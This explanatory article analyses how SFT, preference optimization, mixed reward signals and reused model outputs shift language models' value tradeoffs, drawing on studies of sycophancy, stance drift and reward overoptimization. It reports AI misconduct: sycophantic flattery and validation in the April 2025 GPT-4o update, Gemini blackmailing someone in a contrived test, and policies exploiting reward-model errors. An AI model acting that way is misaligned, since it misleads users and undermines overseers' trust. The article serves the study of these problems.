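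Calculating a separate λ for each prompt would take a lot of computation and might not work on new prompts. A developer could use one λ for all prompts, but that controls only the average agreement, so agreement could still rise on some prompts as long as it fell on others.

Shapira and colleagues did not train a model with the penalty, but they cite Papadatos and Freedman (2024), who reduced sycophancy under best-of-N sampling by subtracting a measure of agreement from the reward. The method depends on reliably detecting agreement, and Shapira and colleagues warn that optimization may exploit a detector's mistakes. For example, if the detector catches only explicit endorsements, a policy could learn to imply agreement by omission.

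The penalty also makes the reference policy's behaviour the standard. That is reasonable for agreement with false beliefs, where less is nearly always better and the aim is to avoid making things worse. It is harder to justify for the tradeoff between candour and kindness, because keeping kind reviews at 30 percent would preserve a ratio that came from pretraining and SFT and that no annotator chose.

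### An early study of all three components

Three years earlier, Anthropic had looked for sycophancy in preference data, a reward model and optimized answers. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues had GPT-4 compare 15,000 pairs of answers from the helpfulness part of HH-RLHF on 23 features, such as truthfulness and empathy. They estimated how each feature affected an answer's chance of being preferred, with the others held constant. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the most predictive features, but no feature changed that chance by more than about 6 percentage points, and truthfulness also raised it.

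The reward model behind Claude 2, which had learned partly from the same data, scored answers to 266 misconceptions, such as common myths about nutrition. It scored a persuasive answer that endorsed the misconception above a bare correction 95 percent of the time. A correction that also explained why the user was wrong usually scored above the endorsement, but for the hardest misconceptions the endorsement still scored higher 45 percent of the time. Crowdworkers also preferred the explained correction overall, but less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. The reward model's weakness may therefore come partly from people's difficulty in spotting convincing falsehoods, which more labels of the same kind would not fix.

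Optimization had mixed effects on three kinds of sycophancy: *feedback sycophancy* (praising what the user likes), *answer sycophancy* (adopting the user's suggested answer) and *mimicry sycophancy* (repeating a user's mistake, such as attributing a poem to the wrong poet). Using the reward model to select the best of up to 32 answers from an earlier Claude model reduced answer and mimicry sycophancy. During the reinforcement learning of Claude 2 with the same reward model, feedback and mimicry sycophancy increased. The opposite results for mimicry may be due to differences in the starting models and training prompts.

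The researchers also isolated the reward model's effect. When they added a request for truthful answers to the conversation that the reward model scored, best-of-N selection produced less sycophantic answers. In a harder test, they drew 4,096 answers from a model instructed to be sycophantic and kept the one the reward model scored highest. On the hardest misconceptions, the selected answer was sycophantic about 75 percent of the time, compared with about 25 percent for an ideal judge that always preferred the truth. The reward model therefore often scored a sycophantic answer above an available truthful one.

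Sycophancy was already present when reinforcement learning began, so Sharma and colleagues concluded that pretraining and SFT had probably contributed. They argued that training with a reward model that strongly discouraged sycophancy should have removed it. By the covariance theorem, that would require answers that correct the user to have clearly higher exponential weights, and the policy to produce enough of them to reinforce. The study tested each component separately, so the results do not show how much of the final behaviour each one caused.

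### Overoptimization

Researchers knew about *reward overoptimization*, another danger of strong optimization pressure, before they worked out how specific behaviours are amplified. In reward overoptimization, a policy's score keeps rising while the quality of its answers falls, because the policy has found answers that the reward model overrates. Amplification can happen without any such error.

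In a 2023 paper on scaling laws, Gao, Schulman and Hilton used a fixed "gold" reward model in place of human annotators and trained other reward models to imitate it. As the policy moved away from the reference policy, its gold score first rose roughly with the square root of the KL divergence, then fell. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes the same pattern across alignment methods and model sizes. Retraining the reward model on fresh feedback slows the decline, but each round helps less than the one before.

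How far a policy can safely move depends on the amount of preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derive that the achievable improvement grows roughly as

$$\sqrt{\min\{\log M,\; K\}}$$

where $M$ is the number of comparisons and $K$ is the KL divergence that the developer allows. Once $K$ exceeds about $\log M$, moving further brings no benefit and risks overoptimization. Because of the logarithm, even ten times as many comparisons raise the useful limit by no more than about 2.3. The formula fitted their experiments closely. They used up to 300,000 comparisons labelled by a reward model with 70 billion parameters, and trained reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on them.

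These curves average over all kinds of prompts, so they are a poor guide to how much optimization to apply for a particular value tradeoff. If only 100 of 10,000 comparisons set candour against kindness, the reward model may still be reliable on writing quality well past the point where it becomes unreliable on that conflict. The gold score could still be rising when the policy stops mentioning the forced rhymes.

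## What training checkpoints show about each stage

The formulas for policy optimization describe where training ends up if it runs to completion. Real runs stop early, start from models that already favor some values, and often train on pairs of answers that express the same values. Two teams have used checkpoints to track how values change during training in practice, and a third compared commercial models with copies that skipped the last stages.

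### Tracking a model's stance on 11 topics

Bhatia and colleagues measured *stances*, meaning whether a model's answer supports, opposes, or is neutral toward a topic such as immigration or climate action. They began with 8,100 prompts that people in 75 countries had written for PRISM. GPT-4o rephrased statements as questions, and the researchers grouped the questions by meaning. They kept 11 topics on which people's values differ and drew 50 questions from each. One of the 550 questions is "Should we close the gates and stop immigration?"

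Every checkpoint answered each question five times. GPT-4o then judged each answer as support, neutral or oppose, and the researchers recorded the probability it gave each label. They averaged these probabilities over the 250 answers on a topic to get a distribution such as 0.60 support, 0.30 neutral and 0.10 oppose. A second judge, Gemini 2.5 Pro, chose the same label as GPT-4o for 93 percent of 25,000 answers.

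The *drift magnitude* of a stance is its average probability at the end of a training stage minus its average probability at the start. *Drift time* is the fraction of the stage's steps that pass before that probability comes within the margin of error of its highest or lowest point. If the average probability of supporting immigration rises from 0.40 to 0.55 in the first tenth of a stage and stays there, the drift magnitude is 0.15 and the drift time is 0.10.

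### How quickly SFT changes stances

The researchers fine-tuned four pretrained-only models: Llama 3 with 3 and 8 billion parameters, and Qwen3 with 4 and 8 billion. They used two SFT datasets, WildChat and Alpaca. WildChat contains real conversations between people and GPT-3.5, and Alpaca contains instructions and answers that an older OpenAI model wrote.

On immigration, training the smaller Llama model on WildChat raised its share of neutral answers by 0.38. The drift time was 9 percent of training, which is the first checkpoint the researchers saved, at 500 steps, so the change may have been faster. Training the same model on Alpaca raised the neutral share by only 0.01 and the supportive share by 0.15.

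The immigration result was typical. Across the 11 topics, WildChat raised the smaller Llama model's neutral share by an average of 0.41, and by 0.73 on abortion. Alpaca raised it by an average of about 0.02. The larger Qwen model changed less, but WildChat still made it more neutral on every topic.

In the published answers, the smaller Qwen model answered the question about closing the gates with a plain no before SFT. After training on WildChat, it first said it had no personal opinions and then gave the arguments on both sides. After training on Alpaca, it again rejected the idea outright. GPT-3.5 often gave disclaimers of this kind, so the WildChat model probably copied them from its training examples. Neither dataset was created to teach a position on immigration.

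Part of the initial jump may come from a difference in prompts, because the pretrained-only models needed the word "Response:" after each question to prompt an answer and the fine-tuned models did not. But the test was the same for both SFT versions, so this difference cannot explain why WildChat and Alpaca had such different effects.

### How small the "minimal" drift was

Bhatia and colleagues then continued training on UltraFeedback or HH-RLHF, using 60,908 pairs from each. They compared PPO and DPO with *simple preference optimization* (SimPO), which, like DPO, learns directly from the pairs but has no reference policy. They conclude that this stage causes "minimal to no value drift", although their figures for UltraFeedback are less uniform than that implies.

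| Change in average probability | PPO | DPO | SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abortion, support | +0.05 | +0.07 | +0.11 |
| Immigration, support | +0.11 | +0.02 | +0.18 |
| Climate action, support | +0.20 | +0.01 | +0.27 |
| Climate action, opposition | −0.01 | +0.10 | −0.03 |

A rise of 0.20 is equivalent to one answer in five changing from neutral to supportive. With only 50 questions per topic, changes of a few hundredths could be noise, but the larger PPO and SimPO changes on climate are less likely to be.

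Compared with the changes from SFT, these changes are fairly described as "minimal" on abortion but not on climate. SFT on WildChat had made the smaller Llama model 0.25 more neutral on climate. If the UltraFeedback figures come from the same model, as seems likely, PPO made it 0.18 less neutral, and SimPO made it 0.24 less neutral, reversing nearly all of the earlier change. On abortion, SFT had added 0.73 to the neutral share, and no algorithm removed more than 0.13.

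All three algorithms lowered the neutral share on all three topics. UltraFeedback may favour direct answers over disclaimers, much as voters on LMArena penalized refusals. If so, a preference about style would have changed the model's apparent politics.

The researchers attribute the small drift to a low value gap. They compared the stances of the preferred and rejected answers in each pair and found that the stances hardly differed in most pairs in both datasets, which fits the earlier audits of preference data. When both answers support immigration and one is better organized, the label gives no information about which stance on immigration is preferred. A small gap can still matter if the few differences all favor the same stance.

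### Pairs with opposite stances

To test this explanation, Bhatia and colleagues built a dataset with a large value gap. They took 9,453 prompts from UltraFeedback and HH-RLHF that related to the 11 topics and had Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct answer each one twice, once as a strong supporter of a position and once as a strong opponent. They made one version of the dataset in which the supporting answer always won and another with every label reversed.

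The appendix gives results for each topic. The table below averages them over all 11, for models that had gone through SFT on WildChat.

| Model and algorithm | Change in support when supporting answers won | Change in opposition when opposing answers won |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 3B, PPO | 0.00 | +0.05 |
| Llama 3 3B, DPO | +0.42 | +0.49 |
| Llama 3 3B, SimPO | +0.17 | +0.01 |
| Qwen3 4B, PPO | −0.02 | +0.01 |
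| Qwen3 4B, DPO | +0.44 | +0.23 |
| Qwen3 4B, SimPO | +0.15 | 0.00 |

PPO barely moved either model. SimPO moved both modestly towards support and hardly at all towards opposition. DPO caused by far the largest changes, so preference optimization can override the values set during SFT when the two responses in a pair express different values.

According to the researchers, DPO strengthens stances that the SFT model already held and only partly shifts the others. The averages for Qwen fit this description, but those for Llama do not. On abortion, DPO raised the Llama model's support by 0.84 under one set of labels and its opposition by 0.90 under the other. Its neutral share fell by about 0.85 both times, so the SFT model must have been neutral at least that often and rarely taken either side. In both cases, DPO made the stance favoured by the labels dominant. On immigration, reversed labels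 raised opposition by 0.46. The paper's main text reports this figure as a change in support, but the appendix shows that support fell by 0.06.

On immigration, the share of neutral answers fell by 0.51 when supporting answers were preferred and by 0.40 when opposing answers were preferred. Both answers in every training pair took a side, so DPO taught the model to take sides regardless of which side was preferred.

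The results for racism suggest a problem with the measure. The Llama model's measured support for racism fell by 0.07 when the winning answers supported it and rose by 0.18 when they opposed it. GPT-4o may sometimes have labeled support for action against racism as support for racism itself. Stances on most other topics moved in the expected direction, so this problem does not undermine the overall result.

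### Why the three algorithms differed

SimPO scores an answer by the average log-probability of its tokens and trains the preferred answer to beat the rejected one by a margin γ. With $|y|$ for an answer's length in tokens and $b$ for a scaling constant, its loss on one pair is

$$-\log\sigma\left(\frac{b}{|y_w|}\log\pi(y_w \mid x) - \frac{b}{|y_l|}\log\pi(y_l \mid x) - \gamma\right)$$

DPO instead scores an answer by how much its log-probability has risen relative to the reference policy. Both algorithms learn from the answers in the dataset, including ones the policy would never write, while PPO learns only from answers the policy writes during training. If a model almost never writes answers that oppose immigration, PPO has almost no such answers to reinforce, even if the reward model scores them highly.

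Bhatia and colleagues attribute PPO's small effect mainly to the KL penalty. PPO moved the model further when they reduced the penalty, so it does play a part, but it cannot be the whole explanation. In the formula for the optimal policy, their settings correspond to an optimization pressure of 20 for PPO and 10 for DPO, so PPO nominally had the lighter penalty. SimPO has no penalty for leaving the reference policy, yet it moved the models much less than DPO did.

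The learning rate, which controls how far each update moves the model's weights, also differed between algorithms. The researchers used 0.00001 for DPO, 20 times the 0.0000005 they used for PPO and SimPO. They followed published recommendations for each algorithm, so the comparison is a reasonable test of common training setups, but it doesn't show that DPO would change values more than the others under matched settings.

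A high learning rate does not produce drift by itself. DPO used the same high rate on UltraFeedback and moved support by only 0.01 to 0.07. The large changes required both a wide value gap and training strong enough to learn from it.

The paper's explanation of why DPO favours existing stances is also doubtful. It attributes this to a stronger training signal when the SFT model already gives the preferred answer a high probability. But DPO compares the policy with the reference policy, and the two are identical at the first step, so every pair starts with the same loss, however rare its preferred answer is. The starting probability matters instead because an answer that starts out common needs less reward to become dominant.

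Developers also have reason to be careful with the paper's advice on DPO's penalty coefficient. A smaller coefficient normally lets the policy move further from the reference policy, but the paper reports that it gave less drift. That could be a misprint or an effect of short training runs.

PPO's apparently small effect on values may depend on the starting model. In the appendix's runs that began from SFT on Alpaca, PPO raised opposition by an average of 0.36 under reversed labels, compared with 0.27 for DPO. An Alpaca model often takes a side, so PPO had more varied answers to work with. However, the appendix prints identical drift magnitudes for Llama and Qwen in these runs. At least one set must be a copying error, and there is no way to tell which model the figures describe. If they are right for either model, PPO does not always preserve the values from SFT.

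### Why a small drift does not rule out amplification

The theory that optimization amplifies preferences can hold even when the preference stage changes little. Under the theory, optimization raises the log-odds of one kind of answer by the reward gap multiplied by the optimization pressure. If the preference pairs don't distinguish between stances, the gap is close to zero, so even strong pressure barely changes the log-odds. UltraFeedback and HH-RLHF seem to be near this case on most of the 11 topics.

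The gap can also be large but have little visible effect, because a heavy penalty or a short run keeps the policy close to where it started. The policy stayed close in the PPO runs on the synthetic pairs, even though the penalty was light. A reward model trained on those pairs could learn a clear preference between the two stances, and an optimal policy under such a light penalty would then take the preferred stance almost every time. The PPO runs therefore probably stopped far short of the optimum.

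The third possibility is that the policy seldom gives the favoured kind of answer. The covariance theorem implies that the same training then produces a smaller drift magnitude. SimPO's results may be an example, because the WildChat models probably opposed most of the topics less often than they supported them.

A developer who sees a stable policy can't conclude that the reward model is neutral. The same reward model could produce a large shift with a lighter penalty, or from an SFT model that gives the favoured answer more often. Reporting changes in log-odds as well as probability would help, since log-odds changes are less sensitive to the starting point. But they are unreliable for very rare stances, where a handful of answers can change them a lot.

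### What a stance reveals about a tradeoff

A stance on a topic doesn't by itself show a value tradeoff. Two models might both give answers that support a carbon tax, with one model's answers accepting lower income now for the sake of future generations and the other's treating the tax as good for income as well. Bhatia and colleagues acknowledge a version of this problem, noting that their method gives economic and cultural opposition to immigration the same label.

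A model's stance on a policy and its ranking of values can also change separately. If training taught a model that a carbon tax costs less than it had assumed, its support for the tax could rise with no change in how it ranks the environment and the economy. Where both principles favour the same policy, the ranking could change without changing the stance.

The neutral label comes closer to measuring a real conflict between principles. A user who asks for an opinion wants a straight answer, and a model that lists arguments on both sides gives up directness for even-handedness. On this reading, SFT on WildChat moved the smaller Llama model a long way towards even-handedness, and UltraFeedback moved it part of the way back. But GPT-4o was also told to use the neutral label when an answer avoided the topic, so a neutral label could mean either balance or evasion.

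### Candour and kindness during preference training

Murthy and colleagues tracked an actual tradeoff with their model of polite speech. If the speaker has privately given someone's cake or poem $s$ stars, the chance of each phrase $u$ is

$$P(u \mid s) \;\propto\; \exp\Big(\alpha\,\big[\omega_{\text{inf}}U_{\text{inf}} + \omega_{\text{soc}}U_{\text{soc}} + \omega_{\text{pre}}U_{\text{pre}}\big]\Big)$$

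The informational term $U_{\text{inf}}$ is the log-probability that a listener would infer the true number of stars from the phrase. The social term $U_{\text{soc}}$ is the number of stars the listener would expect after hearing the phrase. The presentational term $U_{\text{pre}}$ is the log-probability that the listener infers a particular mixture φ of the two goals, where φ = 1 is purely informative and φ = 0 is purely kind. The weights ω set how much each term counts, and α measures how consistently the speaker picks the best phrase.

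Suppose the cake deserves one star. A listener who hears "terrible" thinks one star is 80 percent likely and expects 1.2 stars on average. A listener who hears "not amazing" thinks one star is 30 percent likely and expects 2.2 stars on average. "Terrible" therefore scores 0.98 higher on information and 1.0 lower on kindness, so without the presentational term, the speaker chooses "not amazing" if the social weight is slightly higher than the informational weight.

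In the formula, a change in the exchange rate would change the weights, while more consistent use of the same rate would only raise α. The researchers also asked every model which phrases could truthfully describe each rating, so a change in how a model uses the word "good" is less likely to be mistaken for a change in its values.

They trained eight versions, one for each combination of starting model (Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct or Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct), dataset (UltraFeedback or HH-RLHF) and preference optimization method (DPO or PPO). Each model had one epoch (one pass through the data) of SFT on the preferred answers, then one epoch of preference optimization. They tracked only the second epoch with checkpoints.

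The weights and φ changed most in the first quarter of that epoch. This resembles the early drift that Bhatia and colleagues found, but the learning-rate schedule may be partly responsible in both cases. Developers normally reduce the learning rate as training goes on, so later steps move a model less even if the data still favour a change.

After training, the Qwen models still put more weight on information and less on self-presentation than the Llama models, regardless of dataset or algorithm. They also generally put less weight on kindness. The datasets had a smaller effect, in the expected directions. UltraFeedback led to a higher informational weight and HH-RLHF to a higher social weight, most clearly under DPO. Changing the dataset shifted each model's trajectory up or down but didn't close the gap between Qwen and Llama, much as reward models built on different base models still differed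 after training on the same comparisons.

Both models were already instruction-tuned, so the lasting differences could come from pretraining or from Alibaba's and Meta's own post-training. The first checkpoint also came after the SFT epoch, when each dataset had already influenced the models. Murthy and colleagues suggest that this shared SFT step may have made the models more alike, in which case the original gap between Qwen and Llama could have been larger.

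The comparison between algorithms is better controlled than the one for stances in one respect, because PPO and DPO had the same peak learning rate. Their training curves looked similar on most measures, which supports the suspicion that the learning rate caused much of DPO's apparent advantage on the synthetic stance data. But all the PPO runs used the same reward model, ArmoRM, which was trained partly on UltraFeedback and HH-RLHF. That would tend to make the datasets look less important under PPO and the two algorithms look more alike.

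The main exception was φ, the balance a speaker wants to project. Under PPO, all four combinations of model and dataset ended near 0.7. Under DPO, the Qwen models went almost to 1, while the Llama models stayed more balanced. The shared reward model plausibly pulled every PPO run towards the balance it scored highest, as the theory predicts when optimization pressure is high. However, the weights ω did not converge in the same way. For comparison, people asked to be informative projected a φ of 0.49, and people asked to be kind projected 0.37.

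In the same study, the researchers also tested commercial models they had not trained. When they told the models to make someone feel good, φ fell sharply and the presentational weight rose, but the weight on actual kindness was low. The models were choosing phrases that made the speaker seem kind. The researchers propose this pattern as a signature of sycophancy, which could not be detected by counting kind answers.

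Models with a low reasoning budget had a φ about 0.23 higher than models without reasoning. However, the comparison was between different models, such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so differences in training may account for some of the gap. Raising the budget from low to medium in the same model made no significant difference.

The polite-speech results qualify the conclusion that SFT sets a model's values and preference training does not change them. Preference training on the same two public datasets did shift the balance between candour and kindness. Perhaps those datasets contain more information about tone than about immigration. But the researchers appear to have trained each combination only once, and their error bars cover variation between wordings of the test, not between training runs.

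### Gemini without the later stages

Small open models and public datasets may be a poor guide to commercial training. Google DeepMind's interpretability team provided more direct evidence by comparing SFT-only versions of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash with the production models.

Some tests gave the model a single prompt with an alignment dilemma, and an AI judge decided whether it had made the wrong choice and whether it had noticed that it was being tested. Others measured how often a model refused harmless requests that looked harmful, and how often it complied with harmful ones. In a programming task, the model had to speed up an algorithm and could cheat instead of improving it. The team also ran the models on 50,000 anonymized prompts from users of AI Studio, Google's site for developers.

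The SFT-only and production models had very similar scores across these tests. Google DeepMind concludes that SFT is a good stage at which to intervene in Gemini's behaviour. The refusal tests are the most relevant to value tradeoffs, since a model can nearly always refuse less by accepting more risk. If the later stages had made Gemini much more cautious, its rates of refusing harmless requests and of giving harmful answers should both have changed.

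Both versions had gone through pretraining and SFT, so the comparison can't separate the effects of the two. Gemini's later stages left the scores about where they were, but that doesn't show that reinforcement learning can't change these behaviours. Equal averages could hide changes that cancel out, such as more candour about poems and less about business plans. The team warns that many of the behaviours its judges flagged in user prompts were probably false alarms.

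### Why deleting bad examples often fails

In a follow-up, Google DeepMind reports that even when SFT is responsible for an unwanted habit, deleting the examples that show it often works surprisingly badly. The team studied three habits that Gemini has after SFT: expressing distress when a user repeatedly tells it that it is wrong, doubting that the year is 2026, and blackmailing someone in a highly contrived scenario.

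To trace these habits, the team kept the prompts fixed and varied the model that wrote the answers, called the *teacher*. It used 10,000 prompts from the SFT data of Olmo 3, an open model that did not show the habits. One version of the dataset kept the original answers, which came from two other open models. In the other versions, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Kimi K2.5 or GLM 5.1 wrote new answers. The team then fine-tuned the pretrained-only Gemini 3 Flash on each version.

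When trained on Gemini's answers, the new model still doubted the date and resorted to blackmail. Both habits largely disappeared when it was trained on the other teachers' answers, although the pretrained model and the prompts were the same, so the habits must have come from the teacher's answers. Distress, however, fell when the team switched from Gemini's SFT prompts to Olmo's, and the choice of teacher then made little difference.

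Lower ability is unlikely to be the main reason blackmail disappeared. A model made less capable by the other answers might have missed the opportunity, so the team checked how often each model mentioned it in its reasoning. Training on Olmo's original answers lowered this rate only slightly, and among the runs where the model did mention the opportunity, blackmail was still the least common.

Next, the team looked for the prompts responsible for each habit. For doubts about the date, these were the 734 prompts where an answer mentioned a date. For blackmail, they were the 540 where an answer involved role play. Using Gemini's answers for one of these groups and Olmo's for all other prompts was enough to produce the corresponding habit. Using Olmo's answers for the group and Gemini's for all other prompts removed it. But deleting the group and keeping Gemini's answers for all other prompts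 hardly changed the habit.

When examples of a habit are deleted from the data, the model generalizes from the teacher's other answers instead. The team doesn't know whether the model picks up milder versions of the habit that a filter misses or infers a whole character from the remaining examples. Some habits also have more than one source. Using Gemini's answers on just 89 safety-related prompts where either teacher refused was enough to increase blackmail.

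For an assistant that is too soft on weak poems, this suggests that deleting the most flattering reviews from the SFT data might not fix the problem. The remaining answers might praise essays, recipes and business ideas in the same tone, and the model could carry that tone over to poems. Replacing the flattering reviews with candid ones would show the model what to do instead. This repair is still untested for conflicts between candour and kindness, because the team has not yet tried replacing the answers to Gemini's own SFT prompts, and none of the three habits involves a conflict between two legitimate principles.

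## Mixed reward signals and model outputs reused as training data

Commercial training differs from the simple pipeline in two ways that make it harder to find the source of a shift. Developers usually add several reward signals together, so a tradeoff can change even if every reward model stays the same. They also reuse answers from finished models to train new ones, so a preference that one model acquired in reinforcement learning can enter the next through SFT.

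OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company fine-tunes its models on answers written by people or existing models. The company then applies reinforcement learning with reward signals for whether an answer is correct, helpful, safe, consistent with OpenAI's published rules for model behaviour, and liked by users.

### How an added signal can reverse a ranking

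In the simplest version, the total reward is a weighted sum of the signals:

$$R(x,y) = \sum_k w_k\, r_k(x,y)$$

Suppose a developer's main reward model scores the candid review of the weak poem 0.5 above the kind one. The developer adds a second model, which predicts thumbs-up ratings and scores the kind review 1.0 higher. With a weight of 1 on the main model and $w$ on the second, the kind review's combined score is higher by $w - 0.5$, so the ranking flips once $w$ exceeds 0.5. At $w$ = 0.8 and β = 4, a policy that starts out equally likely to write either review ends up writing the kind one 77 percent of the time, compared with 12 percent under the main model alone. The main model still scores the candid review 0.5 higher, so testing it alone would not reveal the change.

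Adding a new signal can also weaken the existing ones. GRPO rescales the total reward to a standard deviation of 1. If the main signal and an uncorrelated new one both have a standard deviation of 1 and a weight of 1, their sum has a standard deviation of 1.41. After rescaling, a one-point difference on the main signal counts for only 0.71, even though its weight is still 1.

The weights a developer writes down can therefore be a poor guide to how much each signal matters. Olaleye, Moribo and colleagues (2026), in *Whitened Advantage Summation Policy Optimization*, analyse algorithms that normalize each signal before adding it. Normalizing divides a signal's weight by its standard deviation, so a thumbs-up predictor whose scores vary by only 0.1 counts ten times as much per point as a signal that varies by 1. Signals that tend to rise together also reinforce each other. If $\rho_{jk}$ is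 the correlation between signals $j$ and $k$, the covariance of signal $k$ with the total is

$$w_k + \sum_{j \neq k} w_j\,\rho_{jk}$$

Suppose a reward is the weighted sum of three scores, each with a variance of 1. Accuracy has a weight of 1, while user approval and friendly tone have weights of 0.5 each. If approval and tone have a correlation of 0.8 with each other and none with accuracy, they each have a covariance of 0.9 with the total reward, compared with 1 for accuracy. Approval and tone therefore each track the total almost as closely as accuracy does, despite having half its weight.

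Some signals are also easier to satisfy than others. In *GDPO*, Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model on competition mathematics with one reward for correct answers and another for staying under 4,000 tokens. Cutting the length reward's weight from 1 to 0.75 or 0.5 barely changed how often answers ran over the limit, and only a cut to 0.25 made a clear difference. Giving the length reward only when the answer was correct worked better. With their own algorithm, this change raised accuracy on a hard set of problems from 53.1 to 57.7 percent, while the share of overlong answers rose from 0.2 to 12.3 percent.

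A friendly tone is probably easier to learn than accurate criticism, so even a small weight on tone might make an assistant's reviews of poems warmer. To counter this, a developer could try rewarding warmth only in reviews that name the poem's faults.

### Heart reactions as a reward

Users of Meta's chatbot can leave a heart, called a Love reaction, on an answer, and they do so for about 0.1 percent of messages. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) at Meta trained a reward model to predict these reactions. To test the effect of adding this signal, they trained three versions of a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, keeping the weights on helpfulness and safety at 0.7 and 0.3 and changing only the weight on Love.

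| Weight on Love | Change in Love reactions | Change in helpfulness score | Answers containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

The reactions come from a live test with at least a million prompts per version, and the helpfulness scores come from a reward model. Safety scores also fell, by a similar amount in both Love-trained versions. All three runs used the same helpfulness and safety reward models, so the added signal probably caused the losses.

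The researchers found that the most visible change was a more cheerful tone, while length hardly changed. The most heavily trained version sometimes said goodbye repeatedly when nothing called for it. This was a side effect of how people use the heart reaction. They often use it to close a conversation, and messages with "bye" were twice as likely as average to receive one.

Two flaws in the Love model suggest how such a signal could encourage sycophancy, which Han and colleagues did not measure. The model was poor at telling factual answers from false ones, and it sometimes penalized justified refusals because users rarely reward them. Filtering the training data barely helped with refusals, so the researchers relied on the safety reward to counteract the problem. They also suggest rewarding Love only when the helpfulness score is high, and a similar condition worked for Liu and colleagues.

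### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, on 25 April 2025. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. Two days later OpenAI changed the model's system prompt to limit the damage, and on 28 April it began restoring an earlier version.

OpenAI says the update added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with other changes, including to the use of memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial when tested individually, but the company's "early assessment" is that each may have contributed to the sycophancy when combined. It believes the changes weakened the primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that user feedback probably amplified the shift.

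With a weighted sum, changes that pass separate tests can fail together. Suppose the candid review leads the kind one by 0.5 and each of three changes reduces that lead by 0.2. Any one change leaves the candid review 0.3 ahead, and any two leave it 0.1 ahead, but all three put the kind review ahead by 0.1.

OpenAI did not establish all of this explanation. The contents of the update and the behaviour of the new model are not in dispute, and restoring the old version showed that the new sycophancy came with the update. But OpenAI did not publish a run with only the thumbs signal removed, or the weights before and after. It also wrote that memory makes sycophancy worse in some cases, but that it had no evidence of a general increase. The incident is a plausible example of a new signal shifting a tradeoff, as the theory of amplification predicts, but the published evidence doesn't show how much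 of the shift the signal caused.

OpenAI's first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, was simpler. It attributed the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback and described thumbs ratings as something the company already used to teach its models. The two accounts are compatible if OpenAI had previously used the ratings in training in another form, but they don't make clear how large a change the new signal was.

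The version OpenAI went back to also had sycophancy problems, according to the technology site The Decoder. Comparing the two versions would therefore measure only the sycophancy that the update added.

OpenAI did not catch the problem before release because none of its release checks measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but users in a small trial liked it, and the company gave more weight to the users' response. Khaleej Times' *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* cites four employees who said users preferred this version and were more likely to come back to it daily. Choosing a release this way is like best-of-N sampling applied to whole models. If users favour agreement, the choice among candidates can increase sycophancy even if no reward signal does.

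### How OpenAI traced a habit of mentioning goblins

A year later, OpenAI published *Where the goblins came from* (2026), a more detailed investigation of a much less serious habit. It explains why the company's models kept putting goblins and other creatures into their metaphors. After GPT-5.1 launched in November 2025, use of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175 percent and use of "gremlin" by 52 percent, and a bigger increase followed with GPT-5.4.

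The first clue was that most mentions of "goblin" came from "Nerdy", one of the personalities users could choose for ChatGPT. Nerdy produced 2.5 percent of all responses but 66.7 percent of the mentions, so the word was about 78 times as frequent per response there as elsewhere. However, the personality's instructions asked for playful language, so this clustering alone could not show that training was responsible.

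Next, the company compared answers the model had written to the same task during reinforcement learning, with and without the words "goblin" or "gremlin". In 76.2 percent of the datasets, the reward designed to encourage the Nerdy personality tended to score the answers with these words higher. Because the comparison was within the same task, the difference can't be explained by the words appearing more often in easier tasks. The answers could still differ in other ways. Perhaps the reward favoured playful answers in general, and those were more likely to mention goblins.

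The Nerdy reward applied only when the Nerdy instructions were in the prompt, but during training, mentions rose by nearly the same proportion in samples without those instructions. A test that only used prompts with the Nerdy instructions would miss this increase. For example, if the rate tripled from 1 to 3 percent with the instructions, it would also roughly triple without them, from perhaps 0.01 to 0.03 percent.

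OpenAI then searched the SFT data for GPT-5.5 and found many examples containing "goblin" and "gremlin", along with suspiciously many mentions of raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons. OpenAI describes a feedback loop in which a reward makes a habit more common, the model's answers become SFT data, and the next round of training strengthens the habit. GPT-5.5 never launched with the Nerdy personality, yet it mentioned goblins and gremlins more often than GPT-5.4.

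This is good evidence that the habit outlasted the feature that first encouraged it. It is weaker evidence about how much of the habit came through SFT, because GPT-5.5 had started training before OpenAI found the cause, and its own reinforcement learning may have included the same reward. OpenAI has since removed that reward and filtered creature words out of its training data. Google DeepMind's experience with Gemini suggests that filtering alone might not have been enough.

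Mentioning a goblin is a matter of style and doesn't compromise any principle. Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Verbal tics in frontier language models* that counting phrases measures only surface language, whereas detecting sycophancy requires comparing what the model endorsed with what the situation warranted. OpenAI could search millions of answers for "goblin", but to trace a shift from candour to kindness, it would need a reliable judgement of whether each poem the model praised deserved it.

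### When one model's answers train the next

When a model's answers are reused as training data, the stage where a shift appears is a less reliable guide to its cause. In an invented example, the first model is trained with SFT on human-written reviews, 30 percent of which are kind. Each later model starts from the same base and is trained with SFT on its predecessor's reviews, copying their mix exactly. Every round of reinforcement learning uses the same reward model, which scores kind reviews 0.5 higher than other reviews, and β is 2.

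| Share of kind reviews | After SFT | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| First model | 30% | 54% |
| Second model | 54% | 76% |
| Third model | 76% | 90% |

A team that studied only the third model would find that SFT raised the share far above the 30 percent in human reviews and that reinforcement learning added just 14 points. It would probably blame SFT, although reinforcement learning caused the entire rise.

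The KL penalty does not prevent this build-up, because each run's reference policy already includes the previous shift. Three runs at β = 2 have the same effect as a single run at β = 6. Developers may limit the build-up by mixing in human-written answers, or strengthen it by reusing only the answers that the reward model scores highest.

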